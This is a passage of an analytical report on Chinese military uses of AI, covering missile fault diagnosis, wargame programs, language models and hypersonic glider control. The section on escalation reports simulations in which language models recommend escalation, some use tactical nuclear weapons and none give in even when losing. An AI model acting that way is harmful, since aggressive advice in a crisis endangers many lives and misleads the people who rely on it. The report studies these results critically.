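The researchers ran further tests on public data from an aircraft-engine bearing. With plenty of training data, the program was right 98 per cent of the time. When they cut the training set to 50 examples in three categories, accuracy fell to between 40 and 58 per cent, depending on how they compensated for the uneven number of examples per category. Random guessing would score about 33 per cent. In a separate test, they allowed the program to give no diagnosis in doubtful cases. Its accuracy on the rest rose from 92 to 99.5 per cent, but it left 42 per cent of all cases undiagnosed.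 That could be acceptable for a missile in storage, which a technician can inspect, but such a program is much less useful in flight.

### The Rocket Force university's preference for rules

Engineers at the Rocket Force University of Engineering in Xi'an often start from expert knowledge instead. They use belief rule bases, sets of if-then rules that assign a degree of belief to each possible fault. *Fault Diagnosis for Complex Equipment Based on Belief Rule Base* (Lian, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to a laser gyroscope, a navigation device whose accuracy can decline in storage. Experts wrote 27 rules that combine three measures of the gyroscope's drift. One rule assigns complete belief to a "bad" fault if all three are high.

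The researchers had 180 sets of measurements and used 30 per cent of them to tune the rules. The experts' original rules were right 66 per cent of the time, and the tuned rules were right 96 per cent of the time. A random forest, a common method that combines many decision trees, reached 85 per cent with the same data. With so few examples, the experts' rough knowledge gave the program a better starting point. Tuning did not overturn that knowledge, since the belief assigned to a bad fault when all three measures are high fell only from 100 to 92 per cent.

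All 180 sets came from one gyroscope, though, and the researchers split them at random. Many test measurements were therefore probably very similar to ones in the tuning data, and the rules might do worse on a second gyroscope. The study also did not test whether the rules can tell a healthy gyroscope from a failing one, because its three categories were slight, moderate and bad faults.

*An Interpretable Belief Rule-Based Fault Diagnosis Method for Complex Equipment* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a newer study from the same university, concerns an electromechanical actuator, a motor-driven device that moves another part. Experts would have had to supply 324 exact numbers for a full set of rules. The researchers asked them for 48 ranges instead, such as a probability between 40 and 70 per cent, and calculated the rules from those. They then deliberately caused faults on a test bench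 and collected 1,000 samples.

The experts' knowledge alone gave an accuracy of 86.5 per cent, and tuning raised it to 97.5 per cent. All five errors among the 200 test samples were broken screws, so the program missed one in ten broken screws, a fault that can disconnect the motor from the part it moves. The researchers also penalised departures from the experts' ranges during tuning, because they consider transparency a condition for using AI in military systems. An officer can read and challenge such a rule more easily than a neural network. The rule may still be wrong, especially for a fault the experts have never seen.

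### Simulated faults and unfamiliar machines

Data on failures in flight are even harder to collect than data on test-stand failures, so many researchers simulate them. The cruise-missile software identified the right condition in 99.2 per cent of cases, using 200 milliseconds of data, but all the flights were simulations of an American Tomahawk. The faults were sudden jumps or steady drifts in a single sensor, which the researchers acknowledge are idealised. They also took five overlapping samples from each simulated fault, so the 500 test samples of each type represent only about 100 separate faults.

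On a real missile, the software would have to run throughout the flight. If it classified 1 per cent of normal readings as faults and made 100 checks a second, a 50-second flight would produce about 50 false alarms. Designers would have to require an alarm to persist before the missile acted on it, which would use up some of the time saved by fast diagnosis.

Rong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also used simulated data in *Study on Simulation Data-Driven Fault Diagnosis Technology for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, published through Shanghai Jiao Tong University. They trained separate neural networks for four parts of a drone: guidance and control, electromechanical equipment, power supply and airframe. The networks diagnosed power faults most accurately. Separate networks make it easier to locate a fault, but one fault can affect several parts. For example, a weak power supply may slow the motors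 that move the control surfaces and look like a mechanical problem.

A simulator contains only the faults its designers thought of, and its noise may be simpler than that of real sensors. A program can score well by learning these simplifications and then fail on real equipment. It can also fail when moved from one real engine to another, because a vibration that is normal in one design may be a danger sign in the next. Researchers try to solve this by training a program on a machine with plenty of data and adjusting it with a few examples from the new one. *Deep learning based actuator fault identification for hypersonic vehicles* (2024) uses human descriptions of faults to identify faults absent from the training data. Keeping a vehicle under control after an actuator has failed is a separate problem for its flight-control software.

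### Missiles that sit in silos for years

Most of China's nuclear missiles burn solid fuel, including those meant for the new desert silos. The main exception is the DF-5, an older liquid-fuel missile based in silos. Research on pumps and fuel valves could therefore help with the DF-5 and with space rockets, but it is of little use for most of the force.

A solid-fuel motor is a casing filled with rubbery propellant that burns once. In storage it produces no flow, speed or vibration for software to monitor, and a crew cannot switch it on to test it. Over the years the propellant can harden, crack or separate from the casing. When the motor fires, a crack exposes extra propellant to the flame, which raises the pressure and may burst the casing. Engineers look for such damage with X-rays and ultrasound. They also fire or dissect a few old motors to infer the condition of the rest.

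Another method is to speed up ageing with heat. If the damage comes from a chemical reaction with an activation energy of 80 kilojoules per mole, the reaction runs about 30 times faster at 60°C than at 25°C, so a year in an oven simulates about three decades in a silo. The estimate will be wrong if something else, such as damp or repeated temperature changes, causes most of the damage in the silo.

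*A deep learning-based method for fault diagnosis* (2026) covers faults in the ground equipment that engineers use to test solid rocket motors. Its method improved detection accuracy by 8.59 per cent over conventional methods, but the study is not evidence that software can find a crack in a stored missile.

Crews can test a missile's electronics and gyroscopes by switching them on, but these tests may be rare and unevenly spaced. *Health State Prediction of Inertial Navigation System Based on Aperiodic Data* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2025), also from the Rocket Force university, addresses these irregular records. The book *Residual Life Prediction and Optimal Maintenance Decision for a Piece of Equipment*, by Hu, who also co-wrote the gyroscope study, Fan and Wang, links such forecasts to the choice of when to replace a part. A Chinese defence publisher issued it jointly with a foreign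 one.

A working missile cannot be launched if its launch equipment fails, as reportedly happened in 2024 with silo lids that would not open. *A Deep Learning Based Fault Detection Method for Rocket Launcher Electrical System* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2020) studies one part of such equipment. The state-owned arms company NORINCO helped fund the work. NORINCO is best known for army weapons, so the launcher may well be for artillery rockets.

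### Readiness, accidents and hidden faults

Better fault diagnosis makes retaliation more assured if crews act on the results. If 30 missiles survive an attack and 80 per cent of them work, China can launch 24. If 90 per cent work, it can launch 27 without building more. Having more usable missiles after an attack eases the pressure on leaders to fire early. Detecting leaks and electrical faults early also makes accidents less likely, especially in liquid-fuel missiles.

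The same software can make it easier to keep missiles at a higher state of alert, though leaders may still choose not to. If crews can rely on a forecast of wear, they can keep a missile ready until it needs work instead of withdrawing it for routine inspections. This makes a surprise attack less likely to succeed, but if the missiles carry warheads, it also means more of them are ready to fire when a false warning arrives.

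In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025), a security researcher at Stanford University, treats predictive maintenance as one of the safer uses of AI in nuclear forces, because errors there might cause only minor inconvenience. Lin considers an application less risky if people have time to review its output, if they can check that output against the facts, and if the rest of the system can work without it. Software that forecasts when a truck needs new brakes meets all three conditions.

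A stored missile does not fully meet the second condition. When the software flags a healthy missile for withdrawal, technicians open it and discover the mistake, but if it misses a crack in the propellant, the error may go unnoticed until launch. Because operators see the needless withdrawals and not the missed faults, they will tend to raise the threshold for flagging a fault, even if it is already too high.

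Lin's judgement is reasonable for a mistake about one missile, but less so for a mistake that affects the whole force. If 100 missiles each have an independent 5 per cent chance of a hidden fault, about 95 will work, and there is almost no chance that fewer than 85 will. Suppose instead that all 100 share a component, and that there is a 5 per cent chance the software has wrongly passed a fatal defect in it. The average is still 95, but there is now a 5 per cent chance that none of the missiles works. China's leaders would then wrongly believe they could retaliate. If the software instead wrongly reported in a crisis that most of the force was failing, leaders might suspect sabotage or feel pressure to use the missiles while they could.

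Test launches are a good check on this danger, because a single launch can expose a fatal defect that every missile shares. They are a poor way to find faults that affect only some missiles, since it would take 59 successful launches in a row to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than 5 per cent are defective. The test missile must have spent years in a silo, because a new one would not yet have aged.

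## Embedded training and simulated opponents

A working missile can still fail if its crew makes a mistake during the launch. But crews seldom fire live missiles, and radar operators see few hostile aircraft in peacetime. One solution is embedded training, in which engineers build training functions into a radar, launcher or warship so that crews can practise on the consoles they would use in war.

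### How a working console becomes a simulator

A training session usually goes like this:

1. An instructor chooses a scenario, such as four aircraft approaching from the east and a power failure six minutes later.
2. Software calculates the signals that the sensors would receive and feeds them into the equipment behind the antenna. The screens and controls then respond as they would to real aircraft.
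3. The software adds faults. The instructor can pick one for a technician to find, set it to occur at a certain moment in the battle, or leave it to chance.
4. The system records each command the crew enters and when.
5. It scores the crew on measures such as how many targets they found, how long they took, and how many friendly aircraft they marked as hostile.

Li, Ni and Fang (2009) developed a radar simulator because real air targets were too rare to give operators reliable practice. Their computer calculates artificial echoes, and the main difficulty was doing so in real time. To place a false aircraft 150 kilometres away, a simulator must insert an echo one millisecond after the radar sends its pulse, the time a radio wave takes to get there and back. If the aircraft approaches to 75 kilometres, the echo must become 16 times stronger, because its strength varies with the inverse fourth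 power of distance. An approaching aircraft also raises the frequency of the echo, by 6,000 hertz if it flies at 300 metres per second towards a radar with a 10-centimetre wavelength. The simulator must update all this for every target while adding noise and reflections from the ground.

A Chinese patent by Chen Ying covers equipment for testing an embedded training system split between an aircraft and the ground. The tester feeds artificial data through a cable to the airborne part, and a computer displays the resulting virtual radar picture. The listed uses include acceptance tests on delivery, so the designers evidently expected to deliver such systems, but the patent does not prove that any squadron trains with one. Missile crews could use the same method to rehearse a launch order or a stuck silo lid, though neither the patent nor the radar study deals with missile crews.

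Embedded training creates a risk that someone may mistake an exercise for a real attack. On 9 November 1979 a simulated Soviet missile attack appeared on live screens at the American warning centre because an exercise scenario had got into an operational computer. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations and found no attack. Equipment that can show real and simulated attacks on the same screen makes this mistake easier, unless designers mark the exercise unmistakably and disconnect the firing circuits.

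### An army without a war since 1979

China last fought a war in 1979, against Vietnam. The Jamestown Foundation's *Learning Without Fighting* (2019) describes intense concern in China about "peace disease", the decay of fighting skill during a long peace. *Learning Warfare from the Laboratory*, a study by the American research group ISW, reports that Chinese military leaders see wargames as a way to "learn warfare from the laboratory". The navy also uses wargaming competitions to train officers for high-end combat, though Martinson's *The Rise of Wargaming Competitions in the Chinese Navy* finds several drawbacks in the approach.

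Simulators can replace some of the missing combat experience. A crew can learn to run a console quickly and recover from faults, but it will not learn how its members behave under fire. The experience gap with other countries is smaller for nuclear crews, since no missile crew anywhere has fought a nuclear war.

### Programs that play the enemy

Trainees soon stop learning from a simulated enemy that always makes the same moves, so Chinese researchers have built programs that can play wargames. In September 2017, the program Prophet 1.0, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, beat human teams by seven games to one. In April 2018, a program from the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology, which designs rockets, beat players from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences by six to two. The second result is weak evidence that the program was better,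 since a program only as good as its opponents would win at least six of eight games about one time in seven.

Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2023) report in *Intelligent Decision Making Technology and Challenge of Wargame* that most Chinese wargame programs of the following years relied on hand-written rules. One of them, Breeze 1.0 from the PLA's Information Engineering University, uses a behaviour tree, a branching set of conditions and actions such as firing if an enemy tank is in range and moving to cover if not. Its designers gave it different tactics for different scenarios. Like rule-based fault diagnosis, such programs are easy to check but limited by what their designers knew.

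AlphaWar, also from the Institute of Automation, instead learns from examples of human play, then plays against versions of itself and strengthens the choices that lead to victory. In 2020 it passed what its developers call a Turing test, in which experienced players could not tell that it was a machine. The result shows that AlphaWar played like a person, which is useful in a training opponent, but not that it played like an American commander or especially well. Stephen Chen of the South China Morning Post reported in *Chinese AI plays war games like a human* that it trailed the best human players in coordinating units and using weapons. The institute runs a public website for matches between people and programs, so AlphaWar is best understood as a research program rather than PLA training equipment.

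Yin and colleagues write that these games are hard for learning programs because the two sides have unequal forces, dice decide the result of each attack, and destroyed units never come back. They knew of no published work that had solved these problems for wargames. They also found little research on surprises such as a broken bridge, bad weather or unexpected reinforcements, the kind of events an inexperienced army most needs to practise handling.

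A newer program from the same institute, described in *Decision Technology Based on Large Language Model for Wargame* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), plans with a language model. The model assigns tasks to teams of units, then breaks those tasks down for each unit. The teams exchange messages, and after a game the model writes down what went wrong. In one lost game, its vehicles drove ahead of the infantry into an ambush. After several more games, they followed the infantry and took fewer losses. The program improved this way without extensive retraining.

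The program beat AlphaWar in 64 per cent of games when it played red and 86 per cent when it played blue. Blue often has the stronger forces in these wargames, which may partly explain the gap. All the win rates on this map are even numbers, which suggests 50 games per pairing. With so few games, 64 per cent would be compatible with a true rate of about 50 to 76 per cent. Across all opponents and both colours, the program won 81 per cent of its games, and 74 per cent when the researchers removed the messages between teams.

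The most ambitious project is at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* describes a virtual commander with supreme authority over every branch of the PLA in large computer wargames. Its designers gave it a human commander's experience, personality and flaws. They confine it to the laboratory, and it commands no real forces.

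### Three questions to two chatbots

In January 2024, a report about a much smaller experiment caused the share price of the Chinese technology company Baidu to fall by more than a tenth in a day. The South China Morning Post's *China's military lab AI connects to commercial large language models* claimed that a laboratory of the PLA's Strategic Support Force had connected a military AI to two commercial chatbots, Baidu's Ernie Bot and iFlytek's Spark. The military AI supposedly gave the chatbots battlefield data and prompted them without human involvement, and they "successfully predicted" the next American move in a simulated invasion of Libya.

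Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* went back to the Chinese article and found no military AI in it. The researchers, from the PLA's Information Engineering University, had proposed a design for one. Their experiments consisted of three questions:

- They gave Ernie a list of American and Libyan forces and asked how the United States would organise an air attack.
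- They asked Ernie how Libya should respond.
- They gave Spark a map of American, Arab and Iraqi forces and asked what the forces facing Iraq would do next.

Baidu denied any partnership with the university and said that if the researchers had used its model, it must have been the public version. The newspaper later withdrew its claim of a direct link, according to Baidu's statement in Verdict's *Baidu denies involvement in Chinese military AI lab*.

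The "prediction" is also weaker than it sounds. The newspaper placed the Libyan scenario in 2011, but the F-111F bombers, the aircraft carriers and the target, Muammar Gaddafi's residence in Tripoli, match the American raid of April 1986. A model trained on books and news could have answered from memory. The chatbot also confused the history by advising Libya to seek help from Russia, which in 1986 was still part of the Soviet Union. Three answers about past wars are almost no evidence that a chatbot can foresee a new one, and the researchers called the work a preliminary attempt.

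### Language models in training and staff work

By 2026 there was better evidence of PLA interest in language models, though much of it came from companies selling them. DataExa, a company in Xiamen, launched a military model called Tianji in 2023 and can combine it with DeepSeek. *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*, an article in the newsletter China: Technosphere, draws largely on company material. It lists claimed uses that include planning ammunition transport for a theatre command and answering a command academy's questions about how tanks perform at high altitude. The customer list includes the Rocket Force but does not specify what the force bought.

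DataExa also claims that a joint command centre used Tianji to cut the sequence from threat assessment through damage assessment to eight seconds. The eight seconds can only be computing time, because nobody can assess damage before a weapon has arrived. In March 2026 the company launched MilClaw, a military version of an AI agent that carries out tasks on its own.

Language models are attractive for training mainly because they can write scenarios quickly. The PLA hopes to produce detailed exercises with a fraction of the time and staff it needs today, according to Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle*. dev.ua's *Chinese scientists have created an AI military scenario generator* reports that a generator based on DeepSeek can produce 10,000 battle scenarios in 48 seconds. An officer who spent one minute checking each would need about 167 hours, so most would probably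 reach trainees or other programs without human review.

In a Chinese-language study for Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research, Wang (2025) reports that PLA hospitals use DeepSeek for administration and that companies offer the PLA models for training and combat simulation. One supplier of simulation software, Huaru, received a three-year ban from military purchasing in 2024 for breaking bidding rules. Wang concludes that it is impossible to tell how far the PLA's use of AI has progressed. The purchasing requests that Probasco and colleagues studied confirm that the PLA wants staff tools, but not that it has adopted them.

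However, the field is becoming more organised. In November 2025 the Chinese Institute of Command and Control, a professional society, issued a design standard for AI wargames, *Requirements for the design of an intelligent wargame system* (2025). An Air Force communications research unit chairs the society's council.

### How a simulator's assumptions reach a decision aid

Simulated battles can also provide some of the combat data that the PLA lacks. Nouwens (2025) writes in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* that better simulation would train inexperienced forces and supply examples for a future "command brain", which PLA researchers consider a distant goal.

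Wargame programs already use this method. At each moment the computer records the situation, the action a player took, the reward and the situation that followed. From millions of these records, a program can estimate which action is most likely to succeed. A decision aid could then show a commander its estimates for a real battle.

A program trained on simulated battles learns how the simulated enemy behaves, which may not be how a real enemy would behave. Suppose that 80 out of 100 simulated enemies that jam Chinese radars go on to attack, because the designers wanted exercises to end in combat, but that only two in 100 would do so in a real crisis. After training on a thousand battles, the program will put the chance of attack after jamming at roughly 80 per cent. Training on ten million battles will only bring its estimate closer to 80 per cent, although the real figure is 2 per cent.

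The reward can also be misleading. AlphaWar-type wargames reward taking ground and destroying units, and every game involves a battle. A program trained on them may learn how to win a battle, but it cannot learn when a commander should avoid one.

Chinese researchers know about some of these problems. The Information Engineering University team wrote that the simulated environment often determines what kind of knowledge a program acquires. Xiong and Li (2025), in *Digital twin battlefield*, complain that existing combat models interpret events too slowly and cannot update their physics, which harms later predictions and decisions. They propose a virtual battlefield that engineers keep correcting with data from real sensors. Such data would help correct the position of a ship or the range of a radar, but would do much less to correct assumptions about an American president's intentions, which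 no sensor measures.

An enemy might also corrupt the data on purpose. Chang's *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming* advises Taiwan's navy to use false data and decoys against the PLA's wargaming AI. If this worked, the AI could give a Chinese commander confident advice based on staged events.

### Do language models escalate?

A language model carries its own assumptions from its training text. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put copies of a model in charge of eight imaginary countries for 14 turns. Each turn, a country chose from 27 kinds of action, from talks to a nuclear strike. All five models they tested tended to escalate, often through arms races and sometimes without warning. A few games ended in nuclear attacks. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 that lacked the usual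 safety training and was never released to ordinary users.

The problem persisted in later models. In 2025 Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues at CSIS, a think tank in Washington, tested seven models on 400 crisis questions. Qwen2, from the Chinese company Alibaba, recommended escalation more readily than GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CSIS's follow-up, *Hawkish AI?*, found that DeepSeek also gave aggressive advice, particularly when advising the United States, Britain or France. If a PLA unit used such a model to play the American side, its officers might practise against an enemy more aggressive than the real one.

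In early 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 simulated nuclear crises against each other. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 per cent of the games, though all-out nuclear war was rare. No model gave in, even when losing. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated much more under a deadline. This is worrying because a missile attack would impose a deadline.

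These experiments are poor forecasts of how often a crisis would end in nuclear war. The main objection to them is that nobody plans to let a language model run a country. A real leader has advisers and allies and could die in a war, while the model has a short description and a list of options that includes nuclear weapons. Human players also take risks in games that they would avoid in reality. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave the same US–China crisis to 214 national security experts and to language models. The two groups agreed on much, but the models could be more aggressive, and small changes to the scenario altered their behaviour considerably. The games are better evidence about the advice a model would give, since a staff officer who asks it for options would also give it a short description and read its answer.

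### Fast crews and false expectations

Training fairly clearly helps with retaliation. If a launch takes 20 steps and a crew has a 1 per cent chance of getting each one wrong, about 18 per cent of its launches will contain a mistake. If practice cuts the chance of error per step to 0.1 per cent, only about 2 per cent of launches will. Practice also makes accidents less likely and, like more reliable missiles, eases the pressure on leaders to fire early.

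The danger lies more with the officers who judge whether an attack is under way, because exercises contain far more attacks than real life does. In the earlier example, only about 1 per cent of the warning system's peacetime alarms were real. If half the checks in an exercise involved an attack, 99 per cent of its alarms would be real. An officer who has spent years in the simulator could learn to trust alarms that deserve doubt, especially if the scoring rewards speed.

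Instructors can reduce this risk by including many false alarms and giving credit to crews that stop to check. Whether the PLA does so is unknown. Saalman records that in 2024 Xi agreed with President Joe Biden that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement does not cover the exercises in which those people learn what to expect.

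## Neural-network control of hypersonic glide vehicles

After launch, software has to steer a missile. This is especially hard with a hypersonic glide vehicle, which a rocket carries to high altitude and releases. The vehicle then glides to its target through the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. Chinese engineers have published hundreds of papers on steering these vehicles.

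Steering a hypersonic glide vehicle consists of guidance, which chooses the path, and control, which moves the fins or flaps that keep the vehicle on it. A neural network used for control does not pick a target or decide to attack.

### Why a glider is hard to steer

The warhead of a long-range ballistic missile spends most of its flight above the atmosphere, where gravity is almost the only force on it. A glider flies through air for much of the way, and the forces on it change quickly. The force of air on a surface is proportional to the density of the air and to the square of the speed. If a vehicle loses half its speed, the same fin movement has a quarter of the effect, and the full effect returns if the vehicle then descends into air four times as dense. A fixed rule for moving the fin would therefore be too weak at some points in the flight and too strong at others.

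Engineers also know these forces only roughly. Wind tunnels cannot fully reproduce such a flight, and heat alters the vehicle's surface on the way.

The motions affect one another as well. To turn left, a glider rolls left, as an airliner does. Part of its lift then pulls sideways, so less lift holds the vehicle up. The glider sinks into denser air, where the aerodynamic forces are stronger, and correcting for the sinking disturbs the turn.

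### Estimating an unknown force and cancelling it

Control engineers deal with poorly known forces through adaptive control, in which the controller estimates the unknown part while it is running. A cold store is a simple example with one variable. Suppose that heat leaking in would warm the store by 6 degrees an hour, but that nobody has told the controller this figure. Let e be the number of degrees by which the store is too warm, d the leak and u the cooling:

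rate of change of e = d − u

A simple controller cools in proportion to the error, say by 2 degrees an hour for each degree of error (u = 2e). The store settles at 3 degrees too warm, because at that error the cooling balances the leak.

An adaptive controller adds an estimate of the leak, written d̂:

u = 2e + d̂

rate of change of d̂ = e

The estimate rises while the store is too warm and falls while it is too cold. If the store starts 3 degrees too warm and the estimate starts at zero, the store is still 2.2 degrees too warm after one hour, 1.2 after two and 0.1 after five. By then the estimate has reached 5.9, although no instrument has measured the leak.

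Engineers usually use a method named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov to prove that such a controller is stable. They combine the two errors into one quantity, here V = e² + (d − d̂)², and show that it never grows. For the cold store, the rate of change of V is −4e², which is never positive.

If the leak depends on the temperature in some unknown way, a single number is no longer enough, and this is where a neural network helps. A common type, the radial basis function network, adds up many bell-shaped curves, each centred on a different temperature:

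d̂(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + wₙφₙ(x)

Here x is the temperature, each φ is one of the curves, and each w is the height of the corresponding curve. The controller changes each height at the rate e × φ(x), so the curves centred near the current temperature change most. With enough curves, the network can approximate any smooth function over the range they cover. Outside that range, its estimate falls towards zero and is useless.

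The network also cannot make up for limits on what the machinery can do, which engineers call input constraints. If heat leaks into the store at 6 degrees an hour and the cooler can remove only 5, the store warms by a degree an hour however good the estimate of the leak is. The estimate also climbs far past 6, because the program treats the growing error as a sign of a growing leak.

The same mechanism can keep a damaged machine working, which engineers call fault-tolerant control. Suppose the cooler loses half its power. The store warms and the estimate rises to 12, so the controller commands 12 degrees an hour of cooling and the cooler delivers the required 6. The calculation does not distinguish a weak cooler from a bigger leak. Fault diagnosis tries to tell them apart, but an adaptive controller can make this harder by hiding the symptoms. Fault tolerance also requires spare capacity.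 If the cooler cannot respond to commands above 10, it delivers only 5 and the store still warms.

### More than 300 Chinese articles

The broadest survey of Chinese work on these methods is an essay by Saalman (2019) in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*. She reviewed more than 300 articles, drawing on a database of 3,000 Chinese-language papers about hypersonic vehicles and AI. The articles came from the Rocket Force and its engineering university, the National University of Defense Technology, the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology, and universities such as Tsinghua and Beihang.

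Many of these researchers collaborated across institutions. A 2015 paper on neural control with faulty and limited actuators had authors from a naval aviation university in Yantai, Zhejiang University in Hangzhou and the state shipbuilding company in Beijing. For another paper, three researchers at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics worked with a Chinese colleague at the University of Virginia.

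Several articles used radial basis function networks to estimate uncertain aerodynamic forces. Others used fuzzy neural networks, which combine a network with rules that can be partly true, or predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead. Some used an algorithm modelled on foraging bees to search for unknown quantities, and some proposed flying vehicles in formation.

Saalman calls a group of these techniques "AI-based controls", but that label is too broad. The group includes predictive control, sliding mode control (which forces a system back towards a chosen pattern of behaviour) and dynamic inversion (which cancels forces that a model predicts). Engineers can use all three without AI. Some papers combine them with neural networks, but Saalman does not count how many, so the figure of 300 does not show how much of the research depends on AI.

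### Has the research turned to offence?

Only one of the articles Saalman surveyed dealt explicitly with improving glider interception. She writes that ten years earlier Chinese technical articles had concentrated on countermeasures. From this change she infers that China's military orientation is becoming more offensive. She also thinks vehicles meant to defeat American missile defences could well carry nuclear warheads in future, and says conversations with PLA generals and admirals reinforced this view.

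Saalman's selection of papers weakens the first inference. A search for work on controlling hypersonic vehicles will mostly find papers by people who design them. Specialists in defence against these vehicles write about radars and interceptors, and may never mention flight control. Saalman gives no count for the earlier period, so readers cannot measure the shift. Some of her examples are also about vehicles with air-breathing engines, which are not gliders.

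Her own footnotes cite more defensive work than the figure of one suggests. At least three of the papers are about tracking a hypersonic vehicle or predicting its path, which a defender must do before intercepting it. One of these papers uses the Singer model, a standard way for a radar to follow a manoeuvring target.

Another part of her evidence probably rests on a misunderstanding. She cites papers on "global approximation" for hypersonic vehicles to show that Chinese gliders are more than regional weapons. In neural-network control, the phrase normally means that a network can approximate an unknown function over its whole range, as in the cold store, not that a vehicle can reach targets around the globe.

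Later Chinese research also covers defence against gliders. In 2022, scientists at the PLA's Air Force Early Warning Academy published a method for predicting a glider's path, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese researchers say they have developed AI*. A defender usually does not know the vehicle's mass or shape, but its early movements give clues about both. The program filters noise from the tracking data, gives most weight to the latest and most important measurements, and calculates the most probable remaining course. It runs on a laptop, takes up to 15 seconds and narrows the result to a zone averaging 8 kilometres.

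The researchers tested the program only in simulation. At the newspaper's fastest figure, 8 kilometres in two seconds, a glider would travel 60 kilometres during a 15-second calculation. Hot, electrically charged gas around a real glider can also distort the radar and heat signals the prediction depends on. Even so, the work shows that the PLA wants to defend against gliders as well as build them. Saalman's 2026 study cites the program as an example of AI for China's own glide vehicles, although it was designed to help stop other countries' gliders.

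The evidence is better for a narrower claim, that some Chinese engineers want to get past American defences. Five researchers at rocket institutes and Sun Yat-sen University said so openly in a 2018 article, naming aircraft carrier groups and command centres as the defended targets. Those are targets for conventional missiles too, so the wish to penetrate defences is weak evidence of a nuclear payload. The programme's history also points towards conventional weapons. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2017), an American think tank, suggests that China's first glider may have been developed from the DF-21C and DF-21D, two conventional missiles that steer themselves in the last part of their flight.

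### From steering to evasion

A 2022 paper from Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics extends the use of neural networks from control to part of guidance. Osborn (2026) discusses it in *PRC Research on AI-Enabled "Intercept Avoid" Technologies For Hypersonic Missiles*, written for the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute. The Nanjing researchers used deep reinforcement learning, in which a network improves by trial and error and so generates its own training data. They wanted the network to quickly calculate how to avoid several interceptors during the flight, whereas the manoeuvres of today's gliders are mostly programmed before launch.

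Osborn sees a possible link between this research and a 2025 article in China's state-run Global Times that credited the DF-17 missile with a "stronger defense penetrating capability". But the passage he quotes is a general description of the DF-17 that does not mention AI. It introduces the missile as one that first appeared at a parade in 2019, three years before the Nanjing paper. Osborn himself concludes that the similarity proves nothing about what is on board the missile, and doubts that such networks are reliable enough for near-term use.

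A network trained against simulated interceptors has the same weakness as a wargame program trained against a simulated enemy, since a real interceptor may behave differently. An adaptive controller also changes during flight, so engineers cannot test every state it might reach. A conventional missile that went astray in a war could hit a nuclear site or a neutral country, which would be an unintended escalation even though the software had no part in the decision to launch.

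### The DF-17, DF-26 and DF-27 in 2026

The DF-17, DF-26 and DF-27 appear often in discussions of AI and Chinese missile guidance. The DF-17 carries a glide vehicle, the DF-26 is a ballistic missile, and the DF-27 probably has a glide-vehicle version.

| Missile | Range | Status | Warhead | AI on board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF-17 | About 2,000 km | In service | Conventional, according to recent Pentagon reports | Supposed, not documented |
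| DF-26 | About 4,000 km | In service, with about 300 launchers | Conventional or nuclear | Supposed, not documented |
| DF-27 | 5,000–8,000 km | In service, according to the Pentagon | Listed as conventional, but possibly dual-capable | Supposed, not documented |

The Pentagon wrote in 2022 that the DF-17 was mainly conventional but might carry nuclear warheads. Its later reports left out the nuclear possibility, and Kristensen and colleagues do not count the missile as nuclear. Saalman's 2026 study still describes the DF-17's glide vehicle as able to carry either kind of warhead, but her source is a web page from January 2023, before the Pentagon dropped that possibility.

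In June 2026 Chinese state television showed what appeared to be a DF-17 launch, the first such footage from official media. According to Global Times' *Chinese official media showcases DF-17 hypersonic missile launch for first time* (2026), Rocket Force troops said the newest missile systems were more automated and more precise. Automation need not involve AI, so their statement is not evidence that the missiles use it.

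The DF-26 is the clearest case of a missile with both conventional and nuclear roles. Some analysts have written that crews can swap a conventional warhead for a nuclear one even after loading the missile on its truck. Kristensen and colleagues are more cautious, because a nuclear mission needs special equipment and trained people. One brigade, at Korla in China's far west, reportedly has both missions. In September 2025 China paraded a new conventional version, the DF-26D. Accurate guidance lets the missile attack ships if satellites or aircraft supply the ships' positions.

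Sources disagree most about the DF-27. Kristensen and colleagues describe it as a dual-capable missile still in development, but also report an American intelligence assessment that China had probably fielded a few by 2022. They note that a nuclear version would add little, since China's longer-range missiles already cover the same targets. The Pentagon's report of December 2025 lists it as a conventional weapon against ships and land targets. The Tribune's *Chinese military threat grows, according to Pentagon report* (2026) quotes Andrew Erickson of the US Naval War College, who concludes that China is the first country publicly known to have fielded a conventional intercontinental missile. The DF-27 can reach Hawaii, Alaska and the north-western United States.

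In her 2026 study, Saalman calls the DF-27 a prime candidate for AI because it may carry a glider. She infers this, as she does for the DF-26, from what the weapon has to do. Some proposals would use AI without putting a learning program on the missile. In one, described by the South China Morning Post, Chinese military researchers want AI to write separate positioning software for each hypersonic weapon. They expect this to make estimates of the weapon's position 10 to 100 times more accurate.

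### Which warhead, and which target?

Analysts use the term "warhead ambiguity" when an opponent cannot tell whether a missile is nuclear or conventional. Radar can measure a DF-26's speed and course but cannot identify its warhead, so the opponent will know for certain only when the warhead explodes.

Suppose that an American crew detects a single DF-26 in flight during a conventional war. About 100 of the 300 launchers have nuclear warheads assigned to them, but this does not make the chance of a nuclear attack one in three. If China is 100 times more likely to fire any given conventional missile than any given nuclear one, the chance is

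100 ÷ (100 + 200 × 100) ≈ 0.5 per cent

If the crew's commanders think China is losing badly, they may believe it is only twice as likely to fire a conventional missile as a nuclear one. The chance then rises to 100 ÷ (100 + 200 × 2), or 20 per cent. These ratios are invented. As with any missile alarm, the answer depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand.

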